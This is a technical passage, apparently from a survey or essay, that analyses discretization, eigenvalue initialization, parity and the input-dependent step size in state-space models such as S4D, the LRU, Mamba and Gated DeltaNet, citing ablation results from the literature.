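In S4D, Δ affects the size of the eigenvalues, their angle and the weight of the input. The LRU sets each of these separately.

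An eigenvalue's absolute value determines memory length. With a real part of -1/2 and the usual initial step sizes of 0.001 to 0.1, S4D's eigenvalues start with absolute values between 0.951 and 0.9995. Eigenvalues spread evenly over the unit disk are mostly much smaller. Only 2 percent have an absolute value above 0.99, which corresponds to a time constant of 100 steps, and 0.2 percent are above 0.999. A layer with 256 components would have about five above 0.99 and, on average, fewer than one above 0.999. The LRU therefore draws its starting eigenvalues from a ring near the unit circle, and Orvieto and colleagues tuned the ring's inner and outer radii for each task. For Path-X, the ring runs from 0.999 to 0.9999.

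Starting the eigenvalues so close to the unit circle requires the stable form. On the image task, Orvieto and colleagues compared versions whose eigenvalues all started with magnitudes between 0.9 and 0.99. Accuracy was 81.9 percent without guaranteed stability, 88.1 percent with it, and 89.0 percent with both guaranteed stability and input normalization.

Input normalization is necessary because a slowly decaying state accumulates a lot of input. If the inputs are independent random numbers with mean zero (white noise), the average squared state settles at 1/(1 - |λ|²) times the average squared input. For |λ| = 0.999 this factor is 500, so the state is typically 22 times as large as the input. The LRU multiplies the input by a factor γ, which starts at √(1 - |λ|²) (0.045 in this example) and then changes in training.

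Discretization provides a similar factor automatically, since B̄ shrinks with Δ, but this factor suits a slowly changing signal, whereas γ suits unpredictable input. For a real component with A = -1, B = 1 and Ā = 0.999, the zero-order hold gives an input weight of 0.001. A constant input of 1 brings the state to 1 with this weight and to 45 with γ. With white noise of unit variance, the state has a typical size of only 0.02 under the zero-order hold, compared with 1 under γ.

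The range of initial angles mattered only for Path-X. An S4D component that starts at -1/2 + iπn turns by πnΔ per step, so a small Δ slows the rotation as well as the decay. With Δ = 0.001 and 128 components, the angles range from zero to about an eighth of a half turn. The LRU's initial angles are independent of its decay, and on the other tasks they could start anywhere on the full circle. On Path-X, an LRU initialized this way and without normalization stayed at chance even on its training data. With normalization it learned the training data but did not generalize, and it solved the task only after Orvieto and colleagues limited the initial angles to a tenth of a half turn. S4D's small Δ already restricted the angles in this way, although nobody had added the restriction for that purpose.

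These results may also explain why the HiPPO starting matrix mattered so much in S4. Orvieto and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the initial eigenvalues determines whether a model learns long-range dependencies, and that a HiPPO matrix is only one way to get a good distribution.

S4D remains 2.5 points ahead of the LRU on images and 3.3 points ahead on Path-X, but Δ may not be the cause. The LRU and S5 each run one system for all channels, while S4D gives each channel its own, and S5 does no better than the LRU on images even though it has learned step sizes. Orvieto and colleagues ran a cleaner test that changed only the role of Δ in S4. They gave the decay and the input weight separate parameters with the same starting values, and report that performance did not fall. They also report that replacing S4D's zero-order-hold input weight with ΔB gave performance close to the original.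 They give no figures for either test.

They attribute the success of diagonal SSMs partly to the normalization and initialization that discretization produces, so they do not conclude that discretization is unnecessary. They do regard the shared Δ and the continuous-time interpretation as dispensable. The evidence supports both conclusions for time-invariant models on this benchmark, but it does not cover selective models, where a single Δ_t per token coordinates the decay of many components.

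### Why a positive decay cannot compute parity

In selective models, the continuous form can restrict what a layer computes. Mamba-1 (by default) and Mamba-2 combine a real, negative A with an exponential rule, so every Ā_t lies strictly between 0 and 1. The layer can therefore shrink a state component but not flip its sign.

This matters for parity, here the task of reporting at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A single state component can do it with the update

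h_t = (1 - 2x_t) h_(t-1) + x_t.

When x_t is 0, the state stays the same. When x_t is 1, the state becomes 1 - h_(t-1), which swaps 0 and 1. Starting from zero, the input 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the states 1, 1, 0, 1, which are the correct parities. The update needs Ā_t = 1 when x_t is 0 and Ā_t = -1 when x_t is 1.

Without negative values, no such layer can compute parity on sequences of arbitrary length. To see this, let the input consist only of 1s, so that the correct answers alternate forever. Every token is the same, so a component has a constant decay α between 0 and 1 and a constant input b. Its state is then

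h_t = b/(1 - α) + α^t (h_0 - b/(1 - α)).

The second term approaches zero without changing sign, so the state moves steadily toward a fixed value and successive states become almost identical. The layer's readout is a continuous function of the state, so its outputs also become almost identical and cannot keep alternating between two distinct answers.

Adding layers does not remove the obstacle. The next layer receives an input that converges, so its decay and input term also converge. Its step size converges to a positive number, so the limit of its decay is below 1 and its state converges too. The same argument applies to each further layer. A short convolution does not help either, since after a few positions its window contains only 1s.

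A model can still succeed on sequences of limited length by counting. A weighted sum of N components with different decays can cross a given threshold at most N times on this input. A 16-component Mamba-1 channel could therefore change its answer up to 16 times, while a linear readout of a Mamba-2 head could change only once because all the head's components share one decay. Later nonlinear layers could extract more changes from a slowly growing state, but they would have to learn the correct answer for each range of counts. Tests of parity therefore use longer sequences than those in training.

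The bilinear rule can give an S4 layer a negative Ā, but because the layer is time-invariant, it then flips the sign of the state at every position, whether the token is 0 or 1.

### Negative eigenvalues and the delta rule

The simplest remedy is to let the recurrence have negative eigenvalues. Lahoti and colleagues cite Grazzi and colleagues, and Sarrof and colleagues, for the finding that real, non-negative eigenvalues make it harder to track states such as parity. They credit Grazzi and colleagues with showing that negative eigenvalues or non-triangular matrices let linear recurrent networks compute parity and, under mild assumptions, recognize regular languages (those that a machine with finitely many states can recognize).

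Gated DeltaNet, a competitor of Mamba, has a variant of this kind. Its state S is a matrix that stores values under keys. Leaving out an overall decay, its update (the delta rule) is

S_t = (I - β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where k_t is the key, v_t the value and β_t the strength of the update. If the key has length 1, the update multiplies whatever the state holds under that key by 1 - β_t and leaves the rest alone. With β_t between 0 and 1, it erases part of the old value before writing the new one. With β_t up to 2, the factor ranges down to -1, and the layer can flip a sign.

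The delta rule also has a continuous form, S' = k (vᵀ - kᵀS), under which the stored value approaches v. One forward Euler step of length β gives exactly the delta rule. Solving the equation exactly, with k and v constant during the step, gives the same update with β replaced by 1 - e^(-β). The old value's factor is then e^(-β), which is always positive, so the restriction to positive values comes from solving the equation exactly. At β = 2, the factor is -1 with forward Euler and 0.135 with the exact solution.

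An exact solver would therefore remove the sign flips that parity needs, but it would keep the update stable for keys of any length. The Euler version can become unstable once β times the squared length of the key exceeds 2. Both updates come from the same differential equation, so the continuous form alone does not rule out negative eigenvalues. They disappear when a designer combines real decay rates with an exact exponential. As with the bilinear rule earlier, the less accurate approximation lets the model flip signs, which the exact solution cannot do.

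### Parity by rotation

Mamba-3 keeps the exact exponential and gives up real values, so a token can rotate the state by Δ_t θ_t as well as shrink it. For parity, Lahoti and colleagues give the update

h_t = R(πx_t) h_(t-1)

where R(φ) is the matrix that rotates a plane by the angle φ. A 0 leaves the state where it is, and a 1 turns it by 180 degrees. Starting from (1, 0), the input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives (-1, 0), (-1, 0), (1, 0) and (-1, 0), so a negative first component means odd.

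A half turn in the plane multiplies both components by -1. This is the case from the previous section in which a repeated negative eigenvalue has a real logarithm. Mamba-3 can therefore produce a half turn with an exponential rule, but it needs a second state component to do so.

The layer also has to preserve the state while rotating it, which Mamba-3 can do because it computes A_t and θ_t separately. With Δ_t = 0.1, θ_t = 31.4 and A_t = -0.001, each 1 rotates the state by half a turn and preserves 99.99 percent of it, so 97 percent remains after 256 tokens. If A were fixed at -1/2 + iπ, one of S4D's starting values, each half turn would leave only 61 percent of the state, and ten half turns would leave less than 1 percent.

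Errors affect negative eigenvalues and rotation differently. A factor of -0.99 instead of -1 shrinks the state to 8 percent of its original size after 256 tokens, but the sign is still correct. With rotation, small errors in the angle add up, and the sign becomes wrong once the total error exceeds 90 degrees. On 256 consecutive 1s, each turn must be accurate to within about 0.35 degrees.

Lahoti and colleagues raised the maximum length of the training sequences from 40 to 160, then tested the models at length 256. They used one layer for parity and three for modular arithmetic, the task of finding the remainder of an arithmetic expression. Accuracy is scaled so that guessing scores about zero.

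| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100.00 | 98.51 | 87.75 |
| Mamba-3, fixed rotation | 1.56 | 20.70 | 2.62 |
| Mamba-3, no rotation | 2.27 | 1.49 | 0.72 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 47.81 | 0.88 |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues from -1 to 1 | 100.00 | 99.25 | 93.50 |

The version with a fixed rotation is a useful control because its angles follow a fixed schedule regardless of the token. It uses standard rotary embeddings, which Transformers use to encode position. It fails on parity, which shows that complex values alone are not enough and that the token has to control the angle. The scores are the best from a search over two model widths and eight learning rates, so they show that Mamba-3 can learn these tasks, but not how reliably.

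Lahoti and colleagues count Mamba-2 among the models that fail to learn these tasks, but its score of 47.81 on arithmetic without brackets is far above guessing and higher than the score of Mamba-3 without rotation. The result on parity agrees with the proof.

Lahoti and colleagues attribute the older models' failure to their restriction to real eigenvalues, which cannot represent rotations. This explanation is too broad for parity, because Gated DeltaNet also scores 100 and each individual transition in it has only real eigenvalues. The older models lack the negative eigenvalue that parity requires. Rotations by other angles help with counting to numbers above two, and a delta-rule layer can build them from two sign flips along different keys.

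In Mamba-3's coordinates, the parity is in the accumulated angle by which the layer rotates B_t and C_t, not in the stored state alone. Here that angle is π times the number of 1s so far.

### Continuous time as a source of designs

Lahoti and colleagues claim that other views would not have led so readily to any of Mamba-3's three main changes, including the new recurrence. The other views they have in mind are linear attention and test-time training, which treat the state as a memory for key-value pairs. There, the decay can act as a penalty weight in a regression problem, and a complex-valued penalty weight has no meaning. GoombaLab makes a similar case, tracing all three changes to classical control theory and the state-space literature.

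One of these changes is a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) version, in which each head takes several inputs per step instead of one. With four inputs, the layer does up to four times as much computation on a state of the same size. This adds little time to text generation, most of which is spent moving the state through memory. Lahoti and colleagues concede that their MIMO formulation is not directly tied to state-space theory and that other recurrent models could adopt it.

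MIMO, the change with the weakest link to differential equations, also accounts for much of the improvement in language modeling. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 55.7 percent for Mamba-2, 56.4 for Mamba-3 and 57.6 for Mamba-3 with MIMO. MIMO therefore added 1.2 points, and all the other changes together added 0.7.

The complex state has a stronger link to the state-space view, but that view does not require continuous time. The LRU, for example, has complex eigenvalues but no differential equation. The parity update that Lahoti and colleagues use as motivation, R(πx_t), contains no step size. They also note that RetNet, an earlier language model, had a constant rotation and computed it with the same trick. Grazzi and colleagues, they add, had solved parity with negative eigenvalues. A designer who thought only about the recurrence could have arrived at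 token-dependent rotation by asking which update solves parity.

The rotation's benefit for ordinary text is less certain. Lahoti and colleagues write that complex values had generally proved unhelpful for language modeling, and they brought these values back specifically for state tracking. Their perplexity comparison of Mamba-3's components does not include a version without rotation.

Of these changes, the exponential-trapezoidal rule depends most clearly on the differential equation, and its measured benefit is small.

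The older history is better evidence for the continuous view. S4 came out of work on differential equations, and Orvieto and colleagues showed only later that a carefully designed recurrent network performs about as well. They justified their changes with standard arguments about how signals and gradients pass through a network, but they already had S4's results as a target and its surrounding architecture to build on. A small Δ had automatically given S4D several of the properties they had to add by hand, such as eigenvalues near the unit circle, small angles for very long sequences and a reduced input weight.

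## The input-dependent step size as a gate

Time-invariant models such as the LRU can do without Δ, but in Mamba the step size Δ_t changes with every token and controls how much of the old state is kept. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM control this with a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of a value passes through. Gu and Dao prove that Δ_t acts as such a gate in a simple case. Their proof uses the zero-order hold, but Mamba's released code uses the exponential-Euler rule.

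### How Mamba computes Δ_t

In Mamba-1, every channel has its own step size at every token:

u_t = b + W_2 W_1 x_t

Δ_t = softplus(u_t) = ln(1 + e^(u_t))

Here x_t is the vector of all channel inputs at token t. The matrix W_1 compresses it to a few numbers, W_2 expands these to one number per channel, and b is a learned bias for each channel. The softplus function makes the result positive.

Initial step sizes are usually between 0.001 and 0.1, which correspond to biases between about -6.9 and -2.3. In this range, adding a constant to u_t multiplies the step size by a roughly constant factor. For example, a channel with a bias of -4.6 has a step size of 0.01 when the token contributes nothing to u_t. The step size rises to 0.18 if the token adds 3 and falls to 0.0005 if it subtracts 3.

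Gu and Dao first describe a version where W_1 produces a single number for all channels. They reason that if the model is to ignore a token completely, every channel should ignore it. They then let W_1 produce more numbers, so that channels can respond differently. The smallest MambaByte model of Wang and colleagues uses 64 numbers for the 2,048 channels of each layer. Each channel's 16 state components share one Δ_t, so these 64 numbers determine 32,768 decay factors per token in each layer.

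Mamba-2 has one Δ_t per head, so a layer with 2,048 channels and heads of 64 channels would compute only 32 step sizes per token. *Mamba-3 Part 2*, a blog post by Mamba-3's designers, describes a head as a group of separate systems that also share B_t and C_t. The channels of a head therefore differ only in their inputs, and their states all decay at the same rate.

### From step size to sigmoid

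Consider a channel with a single state component, A = -1 and B = 1. The fraction of the state that it keeps is

e^(-Δ_t) = e^(-ln(1 + e^(u_t))) = 1/(1 + e^(u_t)) = 1 - σ(u_t)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(-u)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. Under the zero-order hold, the input weight is

B̄_t = 1 - e^(-Δ_t) = σ(u_t).

Writing g_t for σ(u_t), the recurrence becomes

h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t.

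The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input. With u_t = 0, the step size is 0.693 and the gate is 0.5, so an old state of 4 and an input of 10 give a new state of 7. With u_t = -4.6, the gate is 0.01, and the same old state and input give 4.06.

More generally, a component with A = -a keeps a fraction (1 - g_t)^a of its state. If g_t is 0.5, a component with A = -1 keeps half of its state, while one with A = -16 in the same channel keeps 0.0015 percent. Under the zero-order hold, the update is still a weighted average, now of the old state and B_t x_t/a.

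Two years before Mamba, Gu and colleagues derived the same gate for the LSSL with a different discretization rule, backward Euler, and a different step size, Δ = e^u. For A = -1 and B = 1, backward Euler multiplies the previous state by 1/(1 + Δ) and the input by Δ/(1 + Δ). Substituting e^u for Δ turns these factors into 1 - σ(u) and σ(u).

The two derivations produce the same recurrence but with different step sizes. A gate of 0.95 corresponds to a step size of 3.0 under the zero-order hold and 19 under backward Euler. A sigmoid gate alone therefore does not determine how long a layer's differential equation runs.

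Gu and Dao regard discretization as the principled foundation of gates that designers had introduced as heuristics. The derivations only partly support this. The differential equation explains why the two weights add up to 1, because both rules preserve its resting point. But the sigmoid also depends on the function that produces Δ. With the zero-order hold, an exponential step size would keep exp(-e^u) of the state, which follows a different curve from the sigmoid and equals 37 percent at u = 0 instead of 50. Gu and Dao write that they chose softplus because of the connection to gates, so a sigmoid is the expected result.

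### The gate under Mamba's actual rule

The exponential-Euler rule in the released code keeps the decay e^(-Δ_t) but gives the input a weight of Δ_t. vLLM's *mamba ssm*, a page of documentation for software that runs language models, shows the same update: the program multiplies B by the step size and by the input, then adds the result to the decayed state. For A = -1 and B = 1, the two rules compare as follows:

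| u_t | Δ_t | State kept | Input weight, zero-order hold | Input weight, Mamba's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -4.6 | 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| -2.25 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 0.54 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 1 |
| 1.85 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.865 | 2 |
| 3.98 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 4 |

As in the theorem, the component still forgets exactly the fraction σ(u_t) of its state, but the input weight is close to the gate σ(u_t) only when the step is small. At Δ_t = 2, the weights of the old state and the input add up to 2.135, so the update is no longer an average, and the token's weight is more than twice its value in the theorem.

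The difference remains in the state after a large step. Suppose the state is 1, the next three inputs are all 1, and their step sizes are 0.1, 2 and 0.1. Under the zero-order hold, the state stays at 1. Under the rule in the code, it goes to 1.005, 2.136 and 2.033. The size of the state then depends partly on the step size, even though the input never changed.

Forgetting also levels off, while the input weight keeps growing. Raising u_t from 3 to 6 lowers the retained fraction of the old state from 4.7 percent to 0.2 percent, so almost none of it remains in either case. The input weight nearly doubles, from 3.05 to 6.00. Above u_t = 3, Δ_t therefore mostly scales the current token's contribution.

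Wang and colleagues repeat the sigmoid derivation in their appendix and conclude that the state approaches x_t as Δ_t grows. This is true for the zero-order hold in their derivation. Under the simplified rule in their footnote, the state approaches Δ_t x_t, which has no limit. Lahoti and colleagues describe the code's behavior more accurately when they write that a larger Δ_t discards past information faster and gives the current token more weight.

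*Mamba-3 Part 2* suggests that the simplified rule works well because it approximates the zero-order hold. This can explain the rule's success at tokens with small steps, but it is less convincing for tokens with large steps, which the gate is supposed to let in. For those tokens, either the other weights have adapted to the larger input or the larger input does little harm in language modeling.

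### One number for forgetting and writing

In both versions, Δ_t controls how much the layer forgets and how strongly it writes the current token into the state. This coupling suits two common operations, skipping a filler word while keeping the existing state, which requires a small step, and replacing the old content with the new, which requires a large one.

Storing a new name while keeping everything else is harder, as is clearing the layer's state at the end of a document without storing the token that marks the end. With A = -1, keeping 99.9 percent of the state requires Δ_t = 0.001, and the token then enters with weight 0.001 times B_t. Keeping only 0.1 percent requires Δ_t = 6.9, and in the code the end marker then enters with weight 6.9 times B_t.

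B_t can partly undo the coupling because the layer computes it from the token separately from Δ_t. A component of B_t would have to be 1,000 to store the name at full strength, and B_t would have to be close to zero to clear the state without writing. But all channels in a Mamba-1 layer share the same B_t, so a component of 1,000 would also give the input a weight of 1,000 in a second channel where Δ_t = 1 at the same token.

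A channel adds Δ_t x_t B_t,n to its state component n, where Δ_t and x_t belong to the channel and B_t,n is the same for every channel. The earlier weights in the network could therefore also compensate for the large B_t by making x_t small in the second channel. But x_t would then have to take the step size into account, and would no longer represent only the content to store.

Training can also loosen the coupling between writing and forgetting by changing A. With Δ_t = 0.1 and B_t,n = 1, components with A = -1 and A = -16 both receive the input with a weight of 0.1, but the first keeps 90 percent of its state and the second only 20 percent. With Δ_t = 1 and the same B_t,n, a component with A = -0.01 would receive the input with a weight of 1 and still keep 99 percent of its state. It would mostly add up its inputs, and clearing it would take a step size in the hundreds. But Mamba-1 and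 Mamba-2 use the same A for every token, so the fraction of its state that a component keeps can differ between tokens only if Δ_t does.

Lahoti and colleagues point out that B_t in the Mamba-2 paper of Dao and Gu already includes the factor Δ_t. The recurrence is therefore written h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t, which makes decay and input weight look independent even though both depend on Δ_t. Anyone who changes Δ_t in a trained model to test the role of forgetting also changes the input weight, unless they hold the product of Δ_t and the unscaled B_t fixed.

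The coupling does not seem to be a serious handicap in language modeling, at least when B_t is selective too. Mamba-3 can choose the decay exp(Δ_t A_t) separately from Δ_t because it computes A_t from the token, but a constant A, as noted earlier, performed about equally well. Gu and Dao had predicted this in 2023, arguing that A affects the model only through its product with Δ and that a selective Δ_t is enough.

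### Gated DeltaNet's separate write strength

Gated DeltaNet uses Mamba's formula for forgetting only. With the overall decay that the previous section left out, its update is

S_t = α_t (I - β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where α_t = exp(Δ_t A) and Δ_t is again a softplus of a projection of the token. The write strength β_t comes from a separate projection. Δ_t does not multiply the input, so this layer can forget without writing, or write without forgetting.

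If the key k_t has length 1, the value stored under it changes from its old content to

α_t (1 - β_t) × old value + β_t × v_t.

Values stored under keys orthogonal to k_t only shrink by the factor α_t. With α_t = 0.999 and β_t = 1, the layer fully replaces the value under k_t and keeps 99.9 percent of the values under orthogonal keys. With α_t = 0.001 and β_t = 0, it clears nearly the whole state and writes nothing. Neither case requires an extreme key or value.

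When α_t is 1, the formula above is the weighted average from Gu and Dao's theorem, with β_t as the gate. So Gated DeltaNet has the averaging that Mamba's code lost, but only for the key it is writing to, and β_t controls it instead of the step size.

This leaves little basis for treating Δ_t as a duration in Gated DeltaNet. In Mamba, Δ_t appears in both the decay and the input weight, as it would if a differential equation ran for that long. In Gated DeltaNet, it appears only in the product Δ_t A, the log-decay per step. As the previous section showed, the delta rule is a forward Euler step of length β_t, so the decay and the delta rule would have to run for different lengths of time. Describing the layer by α_t and β_t is simpler.

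Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) combines Gated DeltaNet with attention layers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) uses a variant of Gated DeltaNet with finer control over the decay. Other large hybrids, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-H (2025), use Mamba-2. The meaning of "the gate" in a current hybrid model therefore depends on which of these layers the model contains.

The separate write strength has not produced a clear advantage on general language benchmarks. In Lahoti and colleagues' comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet is only about 0.1 points ahead of Mamba-2 in average accuracy, even though it has the delta rule as well as a separate write strength.

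### What a selective step size added to Mamba

The best evidence on how much the gate contributes dates from the original Mamba paper. Gu and Dao trained language models with about 350 million parameters and made different parameters depend on the token. The table combines two of their ablations. (The second ablation, which supplies the row for B and C, varies only the size of the Δ projection. Its largest setting has the same perplexity as the full model, so B and C were presumably selective throughout.)

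| Parameters computed from the token | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B | 10.15 |
| C | 9.98 |
| Δ | 9.81 |
| B and C | 9.12 |
| Δ, B and C | 8.71 |

Gu and Dao call Δ the most important of the three parameters. Making only Δ selective lowers perplexity by 1.12, more than making only B or only C selective. But when B and C are already selective, making Δ selective too lowers it by only 0.41. Selective B and C with a fixed step size also do much better than selective Δ alone. B_t and C_t can therefore provide much of what the gate contributes on its own, for example by writing filler with a small weight or not reading it out later.

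They also write that the three parameters "synergize". If that means the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains, the figures show the opposite. The separate gains add up to 2.85, while the full model gains 2.22.

The size of the Δ projection shows whether one gate for all channels would be enough:

| Numbers behind the step sizes | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed step sizes) | 9.12 |
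| 1 | 8.97 |
| 4 | 8.91 |
| 16 | 8.84 |
| 64 | 8.71 |

Using a single number, which makes all channels open and close together, gives an improvement of 0.15 out of a total of 0.41. The remaining 0.26 comes from letting channels respond differently to the same token. Gu and Dao argue that all channels should ignore an irrelevant token, and this shared response thus accounts for a little over a third of the benefit. The larger projection adds parameters, but the model with 64 numbers is only 3.5 percent larger than the one with fixed step sizes.

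Another ablation gives some evidence about how much the coupling of forgetting and writing matters. With a single state component per channel, B_t is just one number per token, which can strengthen or weaken writing without affecting the decay. Making B and C selective lowers perplexity from 9.88 to 9.73 in such a model, and from 9.81 to 8.71 in a model with 16 components. Most of the benefit of B_t and C_t therefore depends on having several components, which let the model use different parts of the state for different tokens. Undoing the coupling seems to matter much less, although all channels share the single B_t in this test, so it cannot undo the coupling separately for each channel.

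The same comparison shows that a larger state helps little when the gate is the only input-dependent part. With a selective Δ but fixed B and C, going from one state component to 16 improves perplexity by only 0.07. All 16 components then store the same sequence of inputs in fixed proportions and differ only in how fast they forget it.

Mamba's block contains a second gate, which multiplies the layer's output by a function of the current token but does not change what the state retains. On the Selective Copying task from the first section, the block reached 56.4 percent accuracy with an S4 layer and 99.8 percent with a selective layer. Because many researchers now call any such multiplication a gate, Gu and Dao prefer "selection" for what Δ_t, B_t and C_t do.

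### How training can produce a filter

The ablations show that a selective step size helps, but not which tokens get large steps. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically how gradient descent shapes the gate. The model is a single Mamba layer with one head, followed by a small two-layer network, and the task has two classes. The gate is σ(w·x_t), where w is a learned vector that starts at zero.

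Each token in their data is a noisy copy of one of several patterns. Two of them, P and Q, matter for the class, and the rest are filler. In the first kind of data, the class depends on whether P or Q is more frequent. Shandirasegaran and colleagues prove that w then turns toward P and Q, while its components along the filler patterns hardly change. Relevant tokens therefore get larger gates. The number of training steps and the number of examples needed both grow with the inverse square of the difference between the two frequencies. If P makes up 30 percent of the tokens and Q 20 percent, learning takes four times as many steps and examples as it does when P makes up 40 percent and Q 20 percent.

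In the second kind of data, every sequence contains two copies of P and two of Q, and the class depends on which pair is close together. P and Q are equally frequent, so making their gates larger would not separate the classes. Training barely changes w along P and Q and instead lowers the gates of the filler tokens, which preserves the state between the relevant tokens. Ten filler tokens leave 0.1 percent of the state with a gate of 0.5, but 60 percent with a gate of 0.05. The coupling helps here because lowering the gate stops the filler both from entering the state and from erasing it.

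These results show that gradient descent can produce a filter without explicit instruction, either by opening some gates or by closing others. The analysis is simplified, which limits what the results predict about real Mamba models. It uses the ideal weighted average, so the input weight can never exceed the gate. Under the rule in the code, a relevant token's weight would keep growing with u_t, so training could amplify the token long after its gate had fully opened.

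The simplified model's gates also start much larger than Mamba's. Because w starts at zero and there is no bias, every gate starts at 0.5, so each token initially erases half of the state. Shandirasegaran and colleagues find that the training time for the second kind of data depends on powers of 1/2 whose exponents are the distances between paired tokens, which fits this rate of forgetting. Mamba's usual biases give initial gates between about 0.001 and 0.095. With a gate of 0.01, a token 20 positions back keeps 82 percent of its original weight in the state, compared with 0.0001 percent in the simplified model. A real Mamba layer may therefore gain much less from closing its gates on filler, and may learn mainly by opening them for the tokens it has to store.

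## The input-dependent step size as elapsed time

A gate describes how one token changes the state, so finding how much of a token remains a hundred positions later requires multiplying a hundred gates. The continuous description replaces this product with a sum. In this description, each token advances the differential equation by Δ_t units of internal time, and how much of an earlier token remains depends on the total internal time since it arrived.

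### A clock that runs at uneven speed

Let S_t = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_t be the running total of the step sizes. Between positions j and t, the layer multiplies token j's contribution by one decay factor for each later token. If A is the same at every token, the exponents add:

exp(Δ_(j+1) A) × … × exp(Δ_t A) = exp(A (S_t - S_j))

The difference S_t - S_j is the token's age in internal time. Here are five tokens, the third of which has a large step, and the fractions that two components of the same channel keep of each token at position 5:

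| Token | Δ_j | S_j | Age at position 5 | Kept, A = -1 | Kept, A = -0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.100 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.111 | 0.803 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.819 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Tokens 2 and 3 are adjacent in the text but 2 units apart in internal time. The large step at token 3 adds 2 units to the age of every earlier token, while token 3 itself is only 0.2 units old at position 5. If the step at token 3 had been 0.1, the component with A = -1 would have kept 0.741 of token 2 at position 5 instead of 0.111.

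The input weight also depends on the step size. Under the exponential-Euler rule that Mamba's code uses, token 3 enters with a weight of 2 and token 2 with a weight of 0.1, each multiplied by B_t. At position 5, token 3 therefore counts about 150 times as much as token 2 in the faster component, with a factor of 20 from the input weights multiplied by 7.4 from the decay.

Under this rule, the state decays for Δ_t units of time, then jumps by Δ_t B_t x_t. This is the exact solution of a differential equation in which each token's input arrives as a pulse at the end of its step. The zero-order hold would instead spread the input evenly over the step.

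For a single component, internal time only relabels the decays, since some choice of step sizes fits any sequence of them. Interpreting step sizes as elapsed time becomes informative when several components share the same step sizes, as the 16 components of a Mamba-1 channel do. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs of positions, so such a channel has about 8 million decay factors, one for each pair and component. The 1,000 running totals of the step sizes and the 16 values of A determine all of them.

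But each channel computes its own Δ_t, so a layer with 2,048 channels gives each token 2,048 durations rather than one. A full stop might last 3 units in one channel and 0.01 in another.

### Gates from time warping

Five years before Mamba, *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) derived gates from the requirement that if a network can process a signal x(t), a network of the same type should also be able to process that signal sped up or slowed down. The altered signal is x(c(t)), where the time warp c can be any smooth function that always increases.

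They start from an ordinary recurrent network and treat its update as one forward Euler step, of length 1, of the equation

h'(t) = n(t) - h(t).

Here n(t) is the state that the ordinary network would move to next, the tanh of a weighted sum of the input and the current state plus a bias. Warping the input and the state multiplies the whole right-hand side by c'(t), the speed of the warp, because of the chain rule. The network does not know the warp in advance, so it has to learn a function g_t of the inputs to stand in for c'(t). A forward Euler step then gives

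h_(t+1) = (1 - g_t) h_t + g_t n_t,

which is a gated network. A gate of 0.01 means that the network forgets over about 100 steps. If g_t is a constant, the result is a leaky network, which can handle only a uniform change of speed.

The same substitution turns the equation of an SSM into h' = c'(t) (Ah + Bx). Over one token, the warp c increases by Δ_t, so the running total S_t is the warp, and the exact decay over that token is exp(Δ_t A). S4 corresponds to the leaky network and Mamba to the gated one. The SSM's linear state helps with warping. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) proves that a linear one-unit network can reproduce a simple averaging system exactly and can be warped by changing its parameters, while a tanh network only approximates the system.

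Tallec and Ollivier restrict their argument to gates below 1 because the Euler step is a poor approximation when the time warp is fast. Their gated networks can handle a signal that slows down but not one that changes too quickly. Using the exact exponential removes the Euler step's approximation error, but it does not recover events between two observations.

They tested the theory on the task of outputting the previous character of a random sequence, which is trivial without warping. In the uniform version, every character appears a fixed number of times in a row, and in the variable version the number is random. Plain networks struggled with even moderate repetition. Leaky networks solved only the uniform version, and gated networks solved both perfectly.

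This agrees with the theory but does not show that the gates measure durations. Neighboring characters in the original sequence always differ, so a gate that opens whenever the character changes and stays closed during the repeats would also solve the task. Its internal time would advance once per character instead of once per position. A gate of 1/4 at each of four copies would advance internal time by the same total.

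The learned clocks also became less accurate beyond their training range. When Tallec and Ollivier trained networks on 1 to 50 repetitions and tested them on 100 or more, accuracy fell from 100 percent to around 75 percent at ten times the training length. Gated networks performed better overall than plain ones but got worse faster at the longest repetitions.

Interpreting the gates as elapsed time also gives a rule for initializing them. If the relevant dependencies span about T steps, the initial gates should be near 1/T. With this initialization, an LSTM learned to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750 about seven times faster than with the standard initialization. On Wikipedia text, the compression rate improved only from 1.38 to 1.37.

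*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) adopts this account of gates and notes that a separate gate for each state component lets a network follow several time horizons at once. Mamba-1 does this with a separate step size for each channel.

### A differential equation driven by the input

Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models*, write S4 and Mamba in one form, a linear controlled differential equation:

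dh = A h dω + B dξ

In such an equation, the state responds to changes in the paths ω and ξ, which the model may compute from the input. For S4, ω_t is t. For Mamba, ω_t is the integral of the input-dependent step size, which is the continuous form of the running total S_t. The path ξ carries the input, scaled by the rate at which ω increases.

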